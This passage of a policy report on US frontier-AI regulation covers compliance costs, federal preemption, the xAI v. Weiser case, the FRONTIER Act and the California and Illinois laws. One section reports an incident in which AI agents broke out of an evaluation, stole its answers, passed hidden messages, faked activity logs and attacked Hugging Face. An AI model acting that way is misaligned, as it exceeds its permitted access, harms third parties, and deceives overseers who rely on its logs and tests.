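| Hours in the first year | 1,070 | 2,810 |
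| Cost per hour | $100.61 | $395 |
| Cost in the first year | $108,000 | $1.11 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| Share of training cost | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| Cost in each later year | $28,000 | $632,000 |

Even if the actual cost were ten times the high figure, the developer would spend about 2.2% of its revenue on compliance in the first year. The share would be much smaller for the largest companies.

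A proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers provides a rough check on claims about compliance costs. Officials estimated that it would take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said this was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The higher figure is 0.16% of $500 million.

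These estimates mostly leave out the most expensive possibility, a delayed release. If a new model would bring in $50 million a year, each week of delay costs nearly $1 million in revenue. New York's original bill could have caused such delays by banning unreasonably risky releases, so developers had a financial reason to oppose that clause. The final law has no such ban, and much of the work it requires adds no cost for developers that already publish safety frameworks. The claim that compliance is expensive is therefore a weak argument for loosening the final law further.

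California's privacy rules can be as heavy a burden for a single company. The agency put the initial cost for a typical business at up to $65,312, which is 0.23% of revenue for a business just above the $27.95 million revenue threshold. If ten frontier developers each paid the high figure in the table, they would spend about $11 million in total in the first year, compared with $1.2 billion for the businesses under California's rules. Costs per company can also be higher under a broad law. For AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions in many industries, Rinehart (2025) again used AI models and estimated $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years.

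### Small firms and differing state rules

Writing a notice or a risk assessment costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small firm's income. California's agency expects small businesses under its rules to spend $16,377 a year after the initial cost. That would be 1.6% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million a year and is covered because it buys, sells or shares the personal data of 100,000 people. The California Association of Realtors (2025) warned that each organisation would face costs in the tens of thousands of dollars, and expected consumers to bear them in the end.

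Some claims apply these costs to businesses that would not have to pay them. Arguing for federal action, Crenshaw puts the cost to California's small businesses at nearly $16,000 a year and says that a local coffee shop owner will hesitate to use AI to expand into other states. The rules would not cover most coffee shops, which earn far less than the $27.95 million threshold and don't trade in enough personal data to qualify.

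Differing state rules still add costs, because a company that sells in several states has to check each law and may have to write a separate document for each. But there are fewer such laws than the number of bills suggests. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, counted 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, of which 219 had become law by August. Many of those did little more than set up task forces or applied to a single industry. A narrower tracker, covering bills that would regulate private companies in general, listed 56, of which six had passed. Six laws can still be expensive for a small firm if each requires a different assessment. California reduced that problem by letting businesses reuse a risk assessment written for another state's law if it meets California's requirements, which saves them money without removing a duty.

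## Federal pressure on state laws

Companies that object to following different state laws often ask for a single federal law instead, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Over the past year, the main attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). None of these is a statute. Even so, Colorado agreed not to enforce its 2024 AI Act while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it, before any court had decided whether the act was lawful.

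### What can displace a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The Supreme Court has identified two general ways federal law can override, or preempt, state law, according to a Congressional Research Service primer that MHProNews reproduces. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or courts can infer it from a statute that doesn't mention it. Courts can infer it when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, or when the two laws conflict because nobody could obey both or because the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

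Federal agencies can preempt state law too, but only with legally binding rules that a statute authorises them to make. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to enforce the law. It creates no new rule, so it cannot preempt state law by itself.

A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, even if no federal statute covers the subject. While the case continues, the court can block the law with a preliminary injunction if the challenger is likely to win and would otherwise suffer lasting harm.

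An executive order directs how federal officials use powers they already have. It can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, wrote in December 2025 that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

### How a threat can work without displacing anything

Federal pressure can weaken a state law even if the federal government has a poor legal case. A state that expects a federal lawsuit has to pay for lawyers and may lose, so a weaker law that nobody challenges can seem safer. If a grant is at stake, the state also has to weigh the law against the money. Companies may put off preparing for the law, and legislators who already wanted to weaken it can present the change as a way to avoid a conflict with the federal government.

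Such threats probably work best before a law takes effect. If the federal challenge fails, a company that put off preparing for a future law risks only having to rush, while one that ignored a law already in force risks a penalty.

### From the moratorium to the FTC's statement

Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws in May 2025, when the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban was part of a large tax and spending bill. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association supported it, while 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). A five-year compromise failed in the Senate, which then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.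 Not all of the 99 opposed preemption in principle. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had supported the ban, wanted federal protections for children and privacy in place before Congress stopped the states from acting.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order singles out Colorado's act as a law that may force AI models to produce false results. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It also had to make states with listed laws ineligible for certain leftover money from BEAD, a federal programme that funds broadband networks.

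Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own grants. A state with a law the administration disliked could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money. Such an agreement would leave the statute's text unchanged but remove its effect. But Congress decides what federal grants are for, and a president can't add whatever conditions he likes. The order therefore cuts off the broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

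Two other instructions matter more for frontier-risk laws because they concern reporting and disclosure, which make up most of what California and New York require of frontier developers. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that may compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But no statute clearly gives the commission power over AI models, so a state would have a strong argument that such a standard was invalid.

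The order also told White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress. They could not propose preempting state laws on child safety or a state's own use of AI, or most state rules on data centres. These exceptions limit only the recommendation, so the task force can still challenge laws on the same subjects.

The White House published its recommendation on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The head of CCIA, the technology trade group, said it showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The recommendation has no legal effect unless Congress acts on it.

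The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to AI outputs. It proposed one on 1 July, by a vote of 2 to 0. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would apply this ban to companies that secretly steer their systems away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. A company that obeyed a state law requiring such steering would be breaking federal law. The FTC (2026) therefore considers a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

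The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) weakens this argument because it concedes that a company may be able to avoid deceiving anyone by truthfully describing its model's aims. If so, the company can obey both laws. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs a federal purpose, but that purpose is to prevent deception, and Colorado does not stop companies from telling customers the truth. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists the scope of implied preemption and the effect of disclosures among the questions the FTC left open.

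PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that the statement also targets Colorado's replacement act. That act imposes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, so it is hard to see which part would make a company alter a model's answers. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

### xAI v. Weiser

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to block the 2024 act before its 30 June start date. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the company's four constitutional claims.

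xAI argued first that the act violated its freedom of speech. To prevent algorithmic discrimination, it said, it would have to retrain or constrain its model, Grok, until the answers matched Colorado's view of fairness, and the disclosure duties would also compel it to speak. Courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech. The claim seems stronger for Grok's answer to a political question than for a score that an employer uses to sort job applications, and the act's main duties concerned the second kind of use.

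The company also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the act could apply to a system built anywhere if it affected a single Colorado resident. It added that the burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed any local benefit. This claim is difficult to sustain after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

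xAI's third claim was that terms such as "reasonable care" and "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague to give companies fair notice of their duties. The fourth concerned an exemption in the act for AI systems that widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In xAI's view, this wrote racial and other classifications into law without sufficient justification and denied people the equal protection of the laws.

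The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets it intervene in equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as of general public importance, and its complaint relied on equal protection alone. Like xAI, the department attacked the diversity exemption. It also argued that the act effectively compelled discrimination, because companies that could be held liable on the basis of statistics would adjust their models by race or sex to even out the results. Mekelburg (2026), in *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, reports that the department also accused the law of endangering America's lead in AI. According to Bloomberg Government, the intervention was the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI.

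In the earlier example, a Denver employer's hiring tool passed 24 of 200 men and 16 of 200 women. If the employer equalised the pass rates by adding points to every woman's score, four men would lose their places because of their sex, which is the outcome the department objected to. The employer could instead find out why the tool favoured men and remove a measure unrelated to the job, which would change who passed without scoring anyone by sex. The act required reasonable care, not equal pass rates, so the department would have had to show that companies had no practical way to comply without discriminating.

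No court considered any of these arguments. The parties asked for a pause, partly because the legislature might soon replace the act, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted it on 27 April. In the order, Chung considered only whether a pause was fair and practical, and found that it would save the parties money and would not harm anyone outside the case. According to the order, an earlier version of the request came from xAI and Weiser alone, so Weiser might have agreed to a pause even if the Justice Department had stayed out.

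Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement act 17 days later. The old act never took effect, so the agreement not to enforce will in practice matter only for the new one. The lawsuit is still open, but much of it challenges provisions that Colorado has repealed, including the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the definition that contained the diversity exemption. Both of the Justice Department's claims depended on those provisions. xAI could still argue that the new notices compel speech, that "materially influence" is too vague, or that the act reaches too far beyond Colorado.

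The order allows xAI to amend its complaint when it asks for an injunction, but sets no time for Weiser to begin enforcing the act if xAI never asks for one. He would then probably have to ask the court to end the pause.

xAI's lawsuit explains less of Colorado's retreat than the timing suggests. The act's sponsors had offered to drop its central duty in April 2025, before the executive order, and the governor's working group approved its draft in March 2026, before xAI sued. The order may have influenced that draft, since the order named Colorado and Senator Robert Rodriguez later cited the administration's approach. The lawsuit's main effect was probably to make the old act a weaker fallback during the final negotiations.

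Other states went ahead despite the same pressure. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, and Illinois enacted its frontier law in July 2026. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal pressure seems to have had the most effect where state leaders already wanted to change the law.

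### The case for one national standard

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued for a federal law in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Developers build the most advanced AI systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so residents of states without a law go unprotected. Companies also have to work out which rules apply where. They argued that a law written by both parties would better survive changes of government.

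The argument for federal rather than state regulation is strongest for catastrophic risk. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not be confined to one state, and the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match. If California sets rules that companies follow nationwide, people in other states live under a law written by legislators they can't vote out. A state attorney general may also lack the staff to judge whether a developer's tests were adequate.

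Estimates of the savings from preemption are less persuasive. CCIA's chief economist calculated that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and three similar frontier-risk laws that apply to a handful of developers can account for very little of it.

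In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a route to a national standard that it called "reverse federalism". Congress would copy the parts that the California, New York and Illinois laws share into federal law and then preempt the states. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the proposal would also require federal evaluations before a model's release. But the evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead.

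### The bills in Congress

Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and Trahan proposed a further change in November.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Laws less protective than the bill |
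| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date | Full text not released |
| State laws it would keep | Laws on the use of AI; general laws such as those on civil rights and privacy | Laws on the use of AI; general laws; protections for minors; rules on states' own purchases | More protective laws |
| Status in early December 2026 | Partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act | In committee since 23 July | Summary published on 19 November |

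The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a fact sheet on the draft, said the bill would "federalize" the three states' frontier laws and preempt others, such as a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself did not distinguish between the two groups. A state whose law was "federalized" would still lose it, though its attorney general could help enforce the federal version. On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption, Axios reported.

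The FRONTIER Act would be stricter in several ways than the laws it displaced. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. These requirements would cover some companies that fall below the revenue threshold in California and New York. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safety measures were good enough. Fines could reach $1 million per day for each violation.

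The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and either could be renewed only on a new finding. This power would go well beyond anything left in New York's RAISE Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Capitol Releases, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and left the initial decision to release a dangerous model with its developer.

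Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas shown in the table. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a state could argue that duties already in force are not "new". A court would give more weight to the bill's words than to a summary, and companies might not know for years which law to follow.

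The administration has become more involved in overseeing frontier models. According to Obernolte and Trahan, Trump signed an executive order at the start of June 2026 inviting developers to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review. This review is much weaker than the suspension power in their bill, but the order makes it harder for the administration to argue that nobody should check these models before release. The bill would also restrain the executive branch, because federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure.

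### If state laws go before the federal system works

A preemption clause can take effect on the day the president signs a bill, but a new regulator needs staff, rules and approved assessors. If Congress preempts state laws before the new regulator is ready, developers may go unregulated for a time. Khan calls this the acute risk in OpenAI's proposal, and ARI made the same objection to the FRONTIER Act.

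*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the largest developers up to a year to hire an assessor after the Commerce Department licenses the first one. For illustration, the timetable below assumes the bill becomes law on 1 July 2027, officials meet their deadlines, and they license the first assessor three months after finishing the rules.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
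|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state duties | Immediate | 1 July 2027 |
| Rules on safety frameworks and on licensing assessors | 180 days | 28 December 2027 |
| First licence for an assessor | Three months (assumed) | 28 March 2028 |
| Largest developers must have hired an assessor | One year | 28 March 2029 |
| First assessment report | Six months | 28 September 2029 |

Even on this favourable timetable, the first report could arrive almost 27 months after preemption. Federal agencies can also take much longer than planned. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

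Some of that delay would not reduce existing protection, because no state requires continuing assessments like the federal ones the bill describes. The public would lose protection mainly if state requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports ended before the federal ones began. Khan considers transparency rules the quickest to set up, since developers already publish such documents and Congress could copy California's requirements. Audits are a greater concern because Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, and preemption in 2027 would cancel it before any developer had to comply. Whether the public lost anything would then depend on how soon the separate federal audits began.

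An expiry date would limit the harm if the federal system never worked, but it could also end preemption at an awkward time. Under the June draft's three-year limit and the timetable above, states would regain their powers about nine months after the first assessment report. Under the floor preemption that Trahan proposed in November, more protective state laws would stay in force throughout. Courts might still have to decide whether a state duty that already applies is "more protective" than a stricter federal duty that has not yet taken effect.

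### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace the bipartisan bill as the main route to a federal law. Trahan's switch to floor preemption after the election makes her bill more acceptable to Democrats who want to protect state laws.

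Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His December 2025 order called for a federal law that forbids state laws in conflict with his policy. Floor preemption would not do this, because it sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. Congress may therefore reject a bill that displaces strong state laws, and Trump may veto one that protects them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differing state laws to continue, though the new Congress could also produce a federal standard.

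The election does not affect the Justice Department's task force or the Colorado lawsuit. In that lawsuit, xAI will probably have to ask for its injunction well before Congress can pass a law.

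## Frontier AI laws that held or were strengthened

Companies lobbied against the AI laws that Colorado, New York and the EU later changed, but they also lobbied against laws that have survived so far, so these changes don't show that lobbying weakens laws. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and nobody has weakened it. Illinois copied much of it in SB 315 and added a yearly outside audit, which California had dropped. An explanation of why AI laws get weakened should also account for both of these laws.

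### What California removed before the final vote

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch for models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, and 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

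Legislators had lightened the bill in the last weeks of the session. The analysts listed changes made to satisfy opponents, and the San Francisco Public Press traced several to one set of amendments on 5 September 2025.

| Measure | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the heavier duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
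| Theft of a model's weights | Report it if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if someone dies or is injured |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a catastrophe | 100 | More than 50 |

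Only the last change made the bill stricter. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the narrower eligibility for whistleblowers. Wiener's spokesperson said the amendments came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, but his staff would not say who had asked for which change.

New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it, while California's governor took part in negotiations over SB 53 before the final vote. Both states cut the maximum fine for a first violation to a tenth of the original amount. Only New York's cut counts as weakening a law, because SB 53 was still a bill when its fine was cut. The two states ended up with similar laws, so part of SB 53's better record comes from counting only changes made after a legislature has passed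 a bill.

The remaining requirements were close to what the largest developers already did. They had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model. The act sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and a developer can include the required report in the system card (a public description of a model and its test results) that it would have published anyway. This suggests that laws may survive when they mostly require what companies already do, because companies then have little reason to oppose them.

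The hypothesis is plausible, but SB 53 had other advantages, including the short wait before it took effect. Newsom had also negotiated the text, so he had reason to defend it. Governor Newsom's office (2025) said in its signing announcement that the act built on the report he had requested. The committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents after the September amendments, and three other business groups wanted further changes. The analysts warned, however, that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8.

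### SB 53's first year

According to the San Francisco Public Press, the heavier duties covered five companies when Newsom signed the act: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The state has announced no penalty under the act. The first official figures are due in January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must start publishing yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports.

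The act's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation to steal the answers. Mission Local reported that the agents left one another hidden messages on a board that about 1,200 agents found, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

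That reading is debatable. Like New York's final law, the act covers some deception by a model even if nobody is hurt, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The agents faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking skill. The state could have argued that this was covered, but its officials chose the narrower reading, as agencies in New York City and Colorado had done with other AI laws.

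The public therefore learned about the hack from OpenAI and from the investigators it let in, who came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation. If Snow is right that OpenAI owed the state no report, Bonta would need another ground for a penalty, such as OpenAI failing to follow its own framework.

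The reporting duty produced no evidence about the most important event of the act's first year, which is a problem for the best defence of a light law. Ziosi and colleagues defend the act by arguing that AI changes so fast that strict early rules may be the wrong ones, so a state should first require companies to disclose information and then use it to write better rules. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, similarly called such transparency rules "evidence-generating policy". The gap in reporting did at least show legislators what the definition had left out.

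### Illinois's outside audits

The audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 is a harder case for the hypothesis, because it goes beyond what companies were already doing. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements. KPMG explains that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The law firm Akerman expects the act to apply to perhaps a dozen companies.

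Opponents focused on the audit. Republican senator John Curran complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told a House committee that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk". TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

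Legislators amended the bill to address some of these objections. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that they clarified who could act as an auditor and what an audit should cover, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all asked for changes. Illinois too granted a year's delay, but it did so before enactment, giving opponents a later date without showing them that a deadline could be changed once it was law.

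*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the objection about missing standards was weak because auditors have until 2028 to develop their methods and only have to check whether a company did what it promised. They can do that without deciding how safe a model should be, provided the promises are definite. The center points out that some developers' frameworks say only that the company "may" consult outside experts, so an auditor could not find a company in breach for not consulting them. The audit could even reward vague frameworks, because each specific promise is one an auditor could find the company had broken. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could follow a poor framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

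The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). NetChoice then sent Governor JB Pritzker a letter on 2 June, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), asking him to veto the bill or strike out the audit with an amendatory veto, which lets an Illinois governor return a bill with specific changes. Pritzker could therefore have demanded a rewrite, as New York's governor did, but he signed the bill unchanged on 6 July and criticised Congress and the president for not passing a similar law.

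OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known developers, also supported the bill. Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately answer a reporter's questions about it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. OpenAI had told a Senate committee in April that it still thought the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction by aligning their laws. Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework. A developer that wants one set of rules may accept an audit to get it, especially if its competitors must pay for one too.

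SB 315 therefore shows that a state can enact a duty that goes beyond existing practice, over the objections of several trade groups. It is too early to know whether the duty will last, because no audit is due for another year and KPMG noted in August that the federal government might still challenge any of the three states' laws.

### How the July incident changed the politics

In 2025 OpenAI argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and burden companies. It asked Governor Newsom to treat any developer that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules. But on 21 August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the act.

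OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the earlier stages, when agents passed hidden messages and faked logs inside OpenAI's own systems, unless those acts could also have led to such a breach. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development, which might have caught more of this behaviour.

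The incident can't explain the whole change, because OpenAI had backed Illinois's bill before the hack became public. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader move from blocking state laws to shaping them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all joined talks on that law, which protects children who use chatbots, and OpenAI endorsed the result. Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. A company that helps write a law gets some control over its content, so its support is weaker evidence of a change in its views than it looks. While OpenAI was supporting SB 315, the super PAC that its president had helped to fund was still attacking the RAISE Act's sponsor.

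California's legislature had only ten days left in its session when OpenAI made its request. On the last day, the legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Two of them, AB 1405 and SB 813, created a system for recognising independent AI auditors, which could eventually weaken the complaint that no qualified auditors exist. But the legislature did not change SB 53's definition of a reportable incident.

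Pressure to change SB 53 grew in the autumn. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. In October, Anthropic wrote to him that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). At a hearing on SB 53 on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a package of bills as soon as the legislature returned.

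She introduced the first, AB 1, on 7 December. According to the *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the bill would extend incident reporting to cases like those of the summer and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives are at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. The heaviest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever their revenue.

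*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, adds that the bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The bill has stronger official backing than most because the Assembly's speaker is a co-author and Bonta is a co-sponsor. A second bill, SB 27, would go much further by limiting the share of computing power that developers can devote to AI research. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bills, but their support does not commit their companies.

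These are still proposals. A new governor takes office in January and could bargain over AB 1 as Newsom did over SB 53. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, told Mission Local they did not regret it, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, but the bill never became law, so nobody can test how officials would have applied it.

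Even so, the debate has changed direction. Attention to AI after the incident led to demands to strengthen SB 53 and to New York's RAISE Act 2.0, and there were few calls to repeal either state's law. Culpepper's account of business power would predict something like this. It is also easier to demand a stricter law after an event that the existing one plainly failed to cover.

### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

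Anthropic had a better record of supporting state laws than most developers. It backed SB 53 and SB 315 and sent representatives to the Illinois signing. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Among other things, the draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and SB 315.

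In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the draft would have let the government block a model only if the risk was imminent and as large as a catastrophic risk under California's law. The Commerce Department would have needed an order from a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the department could issue the order itself.

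The draft also required outside evaluators but did not require them to be licensed. Developers could choose and pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

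One argument for involving a court is that a judge can protect a developer from an official who blocks its model for political reasons. Anthropic took the same position in its letter to Newsom. But a court needs time to hear evidence, and the power to block a model applies only when a catastrophe is imminent. Anthropic told its critics that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

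The dispute suggests that a developer's support for a state law can be temporary. Anthropic may have wanted both state laws in place until Congress acted. That position is consistent, and an Illinois sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, shared it, saying that laws like SB 315 make a federal law more likely. A company that supports a state law as a step towards a national standard may still oppose keeping it once that standard arrives, even if the national standard is weaker.

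### Comparing the laws that changed with those that did not

The EU kept the dates for its rules on general-purpose models, even though it changed the dates for the high-risk rules in the same regulation.

| Rules | Companies covered | Most demanding duty | Time from enactment to first duties | Executive's position | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Employers, banks, hospitals, AI suppliers and others | Use reasonable care to prevent discrimination | 21 months | Governor signed with reservations | Replaced |
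| EU high-risk rules | Many, across industries | Make systems accurate, robust and well documented | More than two years | Commission proposed a delay | Postponed |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | A few | Do not release an unreasonably risky model | Three months | Governor insisted on a rewrite | Rewritten |
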